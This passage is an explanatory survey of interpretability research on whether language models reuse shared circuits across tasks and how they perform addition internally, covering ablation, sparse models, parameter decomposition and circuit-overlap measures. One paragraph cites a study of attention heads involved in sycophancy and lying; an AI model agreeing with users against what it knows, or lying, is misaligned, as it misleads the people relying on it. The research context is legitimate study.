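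If the two dimensions of the pentagon are two neurons, and feature 1 lies along the first neuron's axis, then setting that neuron to zero erases feature 1 completely. When only feature 3 is active, its own output is now 0.04 and the output for feature 2 is 0.25, so the network mistakes feature 3 for feature 2. When only feature 2 is active, it still gives the largest output, at 0.60, but feature 3 also wrongly appears, at 0.25. By symmetry, feature 4 behaves like feature 3, and feature 5 like feature 2.

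When one neuron responds to five unrelated features, removing it damages all five, even if the network never uses any of them to compute another. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. If each feature belonged to a different skill, an experimenter who ablated the neuron would find five skills that all seemed to depend on it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showing that they can arise incidentally, from noise or from training penalties that favour sparse activity.

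### Why a network might reuse a computation

A network has a limited number of weights, which is one reason to expect it to reuse circuits. Two separate circuits for addition take up about twice as many weights as one, and the weights saved by sharing a circuit could reduce the loss on other tasks.

Shared gradients are another reason different skills end up in the same weights. Each training step changes a weight according to the combined gradient from all the examples in a batch. If sums and questions about months both pass through the same adder, both kinds of example train it. An adder used only for months would learn only from month questions, which are probably much rarer than sums. Reuse can also widen the range of inputs a computation handles. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, give the example of a network that computes both $a \times b$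 and $(c+d) \times e$. If all the variables have the same range, $c+d$ can be larger than any one of them, so a shared multiplier trains on larger numbers than $a \times b$ would supply.

But the network also has to learn to deliver the numbers to the shared adder in a format it can use, and to send the result back to the right task. Gradient descent improves the weights in small steps from their current values. If building a second adder next to the month inputs lowers the loss sooner than learning this routing, training may well produce two adders.

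Ablating a neuron is too broad an intervention to tell reuse from packing in a trained network, so researchers can instead patch only the direction that carries a number in one task. If both tasks use the same adder, replacing 6 with 7 along its input direction should raise the result by one in both. If the tasks merely share neurons, the patch should change the result of only one. Llama-3.1-8B computes an ordinary sum before naming a month, and that sum is a good candidate for reuse by this standard.

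### Networks that learned addition twice

Csordás and colleagues tested whether reuse emerges by itself in small networks. They trained a network on a full task, froze its weights and gave each weight an on/off switch. They then trained only the switches on one part of the task, with a penalty for every weight left on. The weights that stayed on form a subnetwork for that part. Inverting the switches removes this subnetwork and leaves the rest, so the researchers could see what else depended on it.

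In one experiment, the networks added or multiplied two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input specified the operation. One network was feedforward, meaning it passed its input once through a stack of layers. It had five layers of 2,000 units and learned both operations almost perfectly. Removing its addition weights cut accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Removing its multiplication weights cut accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition. The larger side effect on addition is less surprising given that multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights.

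The researchers also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input in steps and carries an internal state between them. Removing the weights for either addition or multiplication left its accuracy at 6% or less on both. In both networks, however, the shared weights were concentrated in the input and output layers, so much of the overlap may come from reading and writing the same digits rather than from shared arithmetic.

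In a second experiment, networks had to compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adder would have been enough, since the operation and the range of numbers were identical, but the separate units meant there was no convenient connection to a shared adder. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, because a single adder can't handle two sums at once. The LSTM received both pairs together and could have added them in turn.

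| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

Each network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. Presenting the pairs to the LSTM one at a time made no real difference. The method can also detect sharing, so the result isn't simply a failure to find it. When the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other, so that the middle layers could not tell the pairs apart, the switches revealed almost perfect sharing in those layers.

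Sharing in these networks depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. Routing may be the obstacle to sharing weights between similar operations. An ordinary layer has to move data and transform it with the same weights, so it is hard for it to bring two inputs into the same format without changing them in other ways.

Another result complicates the picture of two separate adders. When the researchers removed one pair's weights from only the middle layers and fully restored the input and output layers, accuracy on both pairs stayed at around 90%. They take this to mean that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the sum. The one identified using the switches was sufficient but not necessary. Language models show similar compensation, which makes their ablation results hard to interpret.

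Spare capacity also reduces sharing. The researchers trained a network on a series of image tasks, each showing handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, to undo the shuffle, but new tasks shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier ones as long as the network had free weights. Sharing rose once the free weights ran out, starting with the small output layer. This resembles packing, which a shortage of dimensions encourages.

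Language models differ from these networks in ways that should favour reuse. Every number enters through the same embedding, and each layer applies the same weights at every token position, so a sum at the start of a text and one at the end can use the same adder without special routing. Depth still limits reuse. Csordás and colleagues point out that a transformer can use one multiplier for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$, but not for $a \times b \times c$, because the second multiplication needs the result of the first and so must happen in a later layer. A model might therefore hold copies of the same operation at different depths. Researchers have to measure how much the circuits of different language tasks overlap in practice.

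### Training with almost all weights at zero

One way to see shared circuitry is to train a network with so few connections that a person can follow them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They could widen such a model without adding nonzero weights, so that more concepts could have their own neurons.

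The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense models with the same overall prediction loss. Removing a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

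The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two relevant channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so 32 are not part of this circuit. Following those 32 is a direct way to find out what else the same parts do.

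A circuit for nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This suggests the dense models may use a similar method, though the mistake could have other causes.

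Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They had not managed to scale the sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, so even this much sparsity doesn't remove packing completely.

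A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one a researcher may want to understand. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's activations for quotation-mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary, and the dense model in this example had only four layers.

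A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The paper also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that fits one kind of text may not cover everything the weight does.

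### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished network and splits its weights into simpler pieces. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece, called a subcomponent, reads one direction of its input ($V_c$) and writes one direction of its output ($U_c$). There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate packed features. For example, the pentagon's compression matrix has only two rows but splits naturally into five pieces, each of which reads one feature and writes that feature's direction. Removing one piece deletes one feature, whereas removing a neuron damages all five.

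Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, so the method selects for a set that uses as few pieces as possible on each input. A small trained function assigns every piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for the current input. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1, so a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount and one with importance 1 stays intact. Training rewards low importance values but penalises any change in the network's output.

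Removing pieces in many different combinations reveals those whose effects cancel out. Suppose piece A adds 1 to a logit and piece B subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so an experimenter who only removed them together would conclude that neither matters. Removing A alone lowers the logit by 1, which shows that both affect the output.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks. It also needed much less memory than its predecessor, in which every component was as large as the whole network. However, each of its components lies within a single matrix, so researchers have to combine components afterwards to reconstruct a mechanism that spans several layers.

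Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stronger version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Besides testing random combinations of removals, they searched for the most damaging ones. They say in the post announcing the paper that this search seemed important for identifying which pieces really mattered to an output. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token position.

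Many of the pieces have a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". In the attention layers, most of the pieces that determine where the model attends have weight in every head. This is only indirect evidence that the heads compute something together, but it suggests that studying single heads may be the wrong way to test whether two skills share a mechanism. A piece that matters for both skills would be better evidence of sharing than a head that matters for both.

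The decomposition is still a rough copy of the model. With all the pieces switched on, its prediction loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above 0.1 raised the loss to 2.95, which the original model had reached after about 11% of its training. A longer search for harmful removals also pushed the copy's predictions much further from the original's, with the divergence rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 25.3 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but an "unimportant" piece is still not always safe to remove.

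Their model has less than a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-3-8B. For models with several billion parameters, studies such as Li and Subramani's compare tasks by counting the components or neurons their circuits share, and those counts include packing as well as reuse.

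## How much the circuits of different tasks overlap

Two tasks can share most of a circuit even if they look different. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 384 attention heads. The first is indirect object identification. In one example, the text mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the right answer is "Matthew". The second task is called coloured objects. In one example, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and the model has to name the colour of the pencil. Each coloured objects prompt begins with a solved example, which is enough to make the model always answer with one of the three colours.

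In both tasks the model has to copy one word from a short list of candidates, and a repeated word indicates which one. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and found similar steps in both circuits.

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads link the two mentions of "Robert" | Largely the same heads link the two mentions of "pencil" |
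| Steer the copying | Inhibition heads turn attention away from "Robert" | Content-gatherer heads turn attention towards the pencil's colour |
| Copy | Mover heads raise the score of "Matthew" | Largely the same mover heads raise the score of "blue" |
| Suppress | A negative mover head lowers the score of "Robert" | The same head has almost no effect |

The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that belong to at least one of them, or 78%. One circuit also has the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head, and the other has three content-gatherer heads. Two random sets of heads of these sizes would share only about two heads.

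### Repairing one task with the other's circuit

GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name, but it chose the right colour in only 49.6% of prompts. The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so did not help the mover heads pick out the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

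The experimenter has to know in advance which colours are wrong, so this isn't a practical fix. Part of the gain is also unsurprising, because the negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%, which is more informative because these heads act mostly through other heads. After that change, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. Both effects are expected from the name circuit, so the two tasks seem to share not only the heads but also a working connection between them.

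### What counts as a large overlap

The figure of 78% is a Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Another common measure is the number of shared components divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which here gives 25/28, or 89%. The two measures can differ widely when one circuit is much smaller than the other. As a control, Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit for a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. This circuit has 18 components, four of which are also in the colour circuit. The overlap is 22% of the smaller circuit, and the Jaccard index is 4/42, or about 0.10.

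Half of those 18 components are MLP blocks, which could not overlap with the colour circuit because the search for that circuit covered only attention heads. Four of the nine attention heads are shared, as are four of seven in a second control task, naming capital cities. The name and colour tasks still overlap more than the controls do, but the gap is smaller than the one based on the reported control overlaps of 17% to 25%.

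The overlap between two tasks' circuits also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for heads shared by sycophancy and lying by taking the $\sqrt{N}$ most important of a model's $N$ heads for each task and comparing the two sets. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has 32 heads, and the overlap expected by chance is 32 × 32/1,024 = 1 head. The study also computes the overlap expected when heads are shuffled only within their own layers. Otherwise, two unrelated tasks might appear to share a circuit only because their important heads tend to be at the same depth.

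The overlap was lower in larger versions of GPT-2. In a preliminary analysis, Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each task. Five were the same in GPT-2 Large, and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, even though they were in the top ten for only one. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, so counting identical heads may underestimate how much of the method two tasks share.

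### Sequences and string edits

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) studies more obviously related tasks: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. In GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, the circuits for all three tasks shared a chain of components. One head detects neighbouring members of a series, a second passes this information to the last position, and a third attends to the most recent member. An MLP block in the same layer as the third head then appears to produce the next member. Removing that block reduced the logit difference by more than 90% on every task.

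Lan and colleagues inferred the heads' roles mainly from their attention patterns. To test the detecting head, they gave the model a prompt with the months in order and the numerals shuffled. The head linked the months to each other but not the numerals, so it responds to order and not only to the type of word. They found heads with similar attention patterns in Llama-2-7B.

They also ablated the attention heads from Llama-2-7B's sequence circuits while the model did arithmetic. The model failed on 98% to 100% of two-digit additions and 92% to 96% of subtractions, depending on which of the three circuits they removed. Removing random sets of heads made it fail on 33% and 20%. Lan and colleagues conclude that sequences and arithmetic share circuits. However, the heads that matter for sequences may matter for almost every task, and a comparison with random heads can't rule this out. Removing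 the circuit of an unrelated task would be a better control.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested whether circuits can be combined. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string edits, such as copying a string, reversing it, swapping its ends, or repeating its last symbol ("echo"). For each edit, they searched for a small set of activations that could still do the task when all the others were fixed at their average values.

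Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30. This may not be far above chance, because the circuits are large. The largest kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would score about 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping the ends, and moving the first symbol to the end overlapped more clearly, at 0.36 to 0.42.

Circuits that overlapped more could not necessarily do each other's tasks. These three circuits did worse on other edits than circuits with less in common, but the circuit for writing a string twice could also copy a string once, with 90% accuracy. Scores also depended on which symbols were counted. On the swapping task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 out of 1 for agreement with the full model, because most symbols stay where they are, but it scored 0.01 on the symbols that swapping changes.

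When Mondorf and colleagues merged two circuits, the result could sometimes do a task that neither could do alone. Merging the circuits for writing a string twice and for reversing a string produced one that did the echo task with 78% accuracy. Some of this gain may come from leaving more of the network intact, since the full network can do the task. But merging the reversing circuit with the swapping circuit lowered its accuracy at reversing strings from 96% to 45%. This may be partly because the merged circuit's missing units are set to their averages from only one of the two tasks.

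### Comparing a task's own circuit with everyone else's

Overlap between related tasks is weak evidence of a shared method if unrelated tasks overlap just as much. Li and Subramani raised this objection to all three studies and tested it on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

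An attribution method scored every unit in the model on each of 1,000 prompts per task. The top 10% of units for a prompt formed that prompt's circuit. The task's consensus circuit contains the units that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus circuit, and it is high if the model depends on the same units across prompts.

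Li and Subramani then ablated each consensus circuit and measured the effect on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after the removal of task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 78 points on average. The gap is then only 2 points, so the "addition circuit" is hardly more important for addition than a circuit for science questions. It could still pass the necessity test, which compares it with random components.

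The results depended strongly on the size of the units:

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components were stable from prompt to prompt, but with EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. With RelP, removing the task's own circuit did 5.4 points more damage, but almost all of this difference came from the two Gemma models, where it was 13 to 14 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Removing RelP's component circuits also did only slightly more damage than removing random ones of the same size, so there was less damage that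 could be specific to a task.

Neuron circuits, by contrast, were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across prompts. The exception on specificity was indirect object identification, where removing the consensus neurons did not change accuracy.

### The components that every task uses

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model, and three were attention heads. One head sent on average 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, a pattern known as an attention sink. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, and its focus varied with the task, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in indirect object identification. Li and Subramani take this as preliminary evidence of general-purpose machinery, but they did not analyse what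 the MLP blocks do.

Each circuit also had components outside the shared core, which might have done the task-specific work. To test this, Li and Subramani used a stricter consensus, keeping only components that appeared in the circuit of every prompt. For each pair of tasks, they separately removed the components common to both circuits and those exclusive to one. On most tasks, removing the common components lowered performance the most, and removing the exclusive ones lowered it on other tasks at least as much as on their own.

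Addition was the exception, since removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit for a typical prompt contained all 28 MLP blocks, compared with 17 to 22 for the other tasks. At least six of the components exclusive to addition in each comparison must therefore have been MLP blocks. So addition may rely more heavily on blocks that other tasks can partly do without, rather than on a separate mechanism for adding.

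High reuse can also appear before a model has learned the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that component reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition. Components reused at that stage can hardly be evidence of a mechanism for adding, but they may well do work that every prompt requires.

### Smaller units separate the tasks

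The overlap between tasks nearly disappeared when Li and Subramani compared neurons instead of whole components. The two sets of ARC questions had a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, but no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19 in any model. Two tasks can therefore need the same MLP block but depend on different neurons inside it. They then appear to share circuitry when components are compared, even if they have no computation in common.

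*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six instruction-following tasks. The most important heads and neurons overlapped little between tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons identified for one task usually produced the largest recovery on that task.

But the separation is incomplete. Gemma-2-2B still lost 26% to 31% of its accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks when another task's neuron circuit was removed, although the circuits had few neurons in common. Packing could cause this, but so could shared neurons that the consensus circuits leave out. Those circuits contain only about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt, so two tasks could share many of the rest without affecting the measured overlap.

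A model may use a consistent method even if it reuses few neurons across prompts. If a model looks up the last digit of a sum, 36+59 should activate neurons for 6 and 9, and 12+47 should activate neurons for 2 and 7. The method would be the same, but a consensus circuit would omit any neuron active for only one digit in ten.

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits made of features, which are each meant to isolate one meaning, are both stable and specific. They extracted the features from Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The feature circuits resembled the neuron circuits. Their mean specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and more than 90% for components on every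 task. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons.

The feature circuits also help explain the odd result for indirect object identification. Removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing the most important features for each individual prompt instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

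### How much of the overlap comes from the method

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped even less, with an index of 0.16.

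One reason is that EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, and a model has few of them. In the two Gemma models, its circuits were 93.5% and 98.5% MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a circuit made of the top 10% of components contains 24 components. Two circuits made entirely of MLP blocks would therefore share at least 22, giving a Jaccard index of at least 22/26, or 0.85, whatever the tasks are.

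This can't explain all the overlap. In the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contain more heads, pairs of EAP-IG circuits shared an average of 45% to 49% of their combined components. A typical circuit for one prompt in Llama-3.2-3B has about 50 heads and 20 MLP blocks. Two random circuits with that composition would share about four heads and 14 blocks, or about 15% of their combined components. The excess over chance suggests that the tasks depend on many of the same components. The contrast between components and neurons also appeared with both attribution methods.

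A selection rule can also lower the measured overlap. *CASS* (2026), a study of how to merge models, selects the heads whose contribution to a task is furthest above their average contribution across tasks. It reports low overlap for many pairs of tasks, but its rule largely excludes heads that are equally useful for every task. The moderate overlap it found between coding and mathematics is more interesting because general-purpose heads are less likely to account for it.

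### When overlap is evidence of a shared algorithm

When circuits are compared by whole components, general infrastructure is the most plausible explanation for most of the overlap. Unrelated tasks share the same MLP blocks, and removing those blocks damages performance on all of the tasks. The coarse units and the choice of method exaggerate the overlap. Packing probably contributes too, but ablating whole neurons or blocks can't show how much.

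None of this rules out shared algorithms. Li and Subramani suggest that reusable computations may help models to generalise, in which case the common components would be worth studying. But an overlap count can't identify such a computation. The repair of GPT-2 Medium is better evidence of one because Merullo and colleagues changed particular heads and the later heads responded as expected from the other task's circuit. They also compared only attention heads, so the MLP blocks that dominate Li and Subramani's shared core did not contribute to the 78% overlap.

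Transfer during training is another kind of evidence, since learning one task should help a model learn another that uses the same computation. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) looks for this in small transformers, with six layers of six heads, that learn reversed addition and reversed subtraction. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average and recorded the drop in accuracy on each task. They measured circuit similarity by the average absolute difference between the two sets of drops, and examined how this correlated with generalisation to longer numbers during training.

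This measure doesn't need a cut-off between heads inside and outside a circuit, but a small difference can be misleading. If two tasks each lose 90 points of accuracy without one head, and that head is different for each task, the average difference over all 36 heads is only 5 points. The maps would look similar even though the tasks depended on separate heads.

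## How language models add two numbers

Counting shared heads and neurons shows where two tasks overlap in a network, but not what the shared parts do. Researchers have come closest to explaining this for addition, and they have two main accounts of how a model adds within one forward pass. In one, many neurons each apply a partial rule, and the number that best fits the rules gets the highest score. In the other, the model represents numbers as points on circles and adds them by rotation. Both accounts start from the same route through the network.

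### From the operands to the equals sign

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, traced that route in GPT-J. They gave the model questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with numbers up to 300, and replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with its output on a different question. This patching had large effects in three places: the first MLP block at the positions of the two numbers, and attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last position.

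A block with a large effect could be carrying either the two numbers or their sum. To find out which, Stolfo and colleagues patched between questions with the same answer, such as 25+7 and 14+18. This should still affect the output if the block carries the numbers, but not if it carries the sum, which is the same in both questions. The effect of the MLP blocks around layer 20 fell sharply, while the effect of attention kept much the same pattern. Attention therefore seems to bring the numbers to the last position, where the later MLP blocks produce the sum.

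The researchers confirmed the route in Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. They also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on questions with three numbers until it got about 40% right, and the late MLP effect appeared with this training. These experiments show where the model forms the answer but not how the MLP blocks form it.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues followed the same route in Llama-3-8B down to single neurons. They first checked that their circuit was sufficient, by fixing everything outside it at its average over arithmetic prompts. The circuit's score, or faithfulness, was

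$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{none}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{none}}}$$

where $L$ is the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, and "none" means that every component is fixed at its average. The score averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This isn't the same as 96% accuracy, since a circuit can score well while putting a wrong number slightly ahead of the right one.

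Only a few neurons in the later MLP blocks had much effect. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough to preserve most of the behaviour for one operation. Roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons mattered only for that operation.

The researchers studied each neuron by plotting its activation for every pair of numbers and looking up which answers its output vector favours. One neuron fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and favours answers in that range. Others respond to a property of one operand, such as whether it is even, and often pass information to later layers without favouring particular answers.

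Three such rules could single out 95 as the answer to 36+59. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 90 to 110, another adds 1 to every number ending in 5, and a third adds 1 to every number from 80 to 100. Then 95 scores 3, and no other number scores more than 2. No single rule determines the answer, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

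An automated procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one type of rule the researchers had defined. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the prompts that activated the neuron most and the prompts the rule should cover, so a label may fit a neuron only roughly. The researchers then tested the rules by ablation in two ways.

First they zeroed all the neurons of one type and compared 100 prompts that those neurons' rule covers with 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered prompts started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points. It fell by less on the others. They zeroed the same neurons for both groups, so general damage can't easily explain the difference. The drop was partial because some neurons miss prompts that their rule should cover and other rules still support the right answer.

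The second test took one prompt at a time and removed neurons from several of the rules that apply to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply. This comparison is a weak control, because neurons whose rules don't apply are mostly inactive on that prompt. The test shows the removed neurons help produce the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the rules describe them correctly.

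In a comparison of 50 sums that Llama-3-8B got right and 50 it got wrong, the wrong ones had more neurons with applicable rules on average, so a lack of such rules doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, either because they fired weakly or because their output vectors favoured it too little.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 of a prompt's heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. Pythia therefore does not seem to have replaced an earlier working method, such as a table of whole sums, with heuristics. The analysis begins at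 step 23,000 because Pythia got most sums wrong before then, so it does not show what the model was doing earlier.

### Numbers as positions on circles

The circular account starts from how a model represents a number. For a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle

$$\theta_T(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{n}{T}$$

and the model stores the coordinates $\cos\theta_T(n)$ and $\sin\theta_T(n)$. On the circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a position. On the circle with period 2, even numbers are on one side and odd numbers on the other.

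Adding two numbers means adding their angles. With period 10, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of every number ending in 5. With period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum is 342°, the position of 95.

The large circle could in principle identify 95 without any help, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the circle with period 10, neighbours are 36° apart. A model can combine the two by giving each candidate answer a score of $\cos\theta_T(n-95)$ on every circle and adding the scores. With equal weights, the totals are:

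| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods easily separate 95 from 94, but not from 85 or 105. The four circles together can't separate 95 from 195, so the model also needs some other signal of size.

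*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found such waves in GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model got 99.7% of held-out sums right. The logit lens showed that the prediction in the middle layers was often within 10 of the right answer before later layers produced the exact sum. For 15+93, the MLP block in layer 33 pushed the prediction towards even numbers, and other layers pushed it towards numbers with the right last digit or numbers near 108.

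Across the test set, the strongest short waves in the scores had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. To test whether the waves mattered, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long ones (periods above about 10.4) or the short ones from the outputs of the attention layers, the MLP blocks or both.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% correct | 35.9% correct | 5.9% correct |
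| Short periods | 78.4% correct | 98.1% correct | 27.1% correct |

The errors also differed. Without the long waves from the MLP blocks, the model tended to get the last digit right but miss by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves from attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer while attention mainly determines the last digit. The MLP blocks also carry some information about the last digit, since removing the short waves from both components hurt performance far more than removing them from attention alone (last column).

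Much of this structure comes from the embeddings, which acquire it during pre-training on ordinary text. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) from random weights on the same sums, and it got 54% of the test sums right. When they gave it fixed number embeddings from a pre-trained model and started everything else from random weights, it got 100% right in all five runs.

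This result is also good evidence that the model doesn't look up whole sums in a table. An embedding holds one vector per number, so it can't store a sum for each pair. The training set contained 80% of the pairs, so a model that had memorised their sums and could apply $a+b=b+a$ would get at most about 80% of the test pairs right.

### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in general-purpose models that they had not fine-tuned on sums. They modelled the residual stream at a number's position as a combination of a straight line and circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

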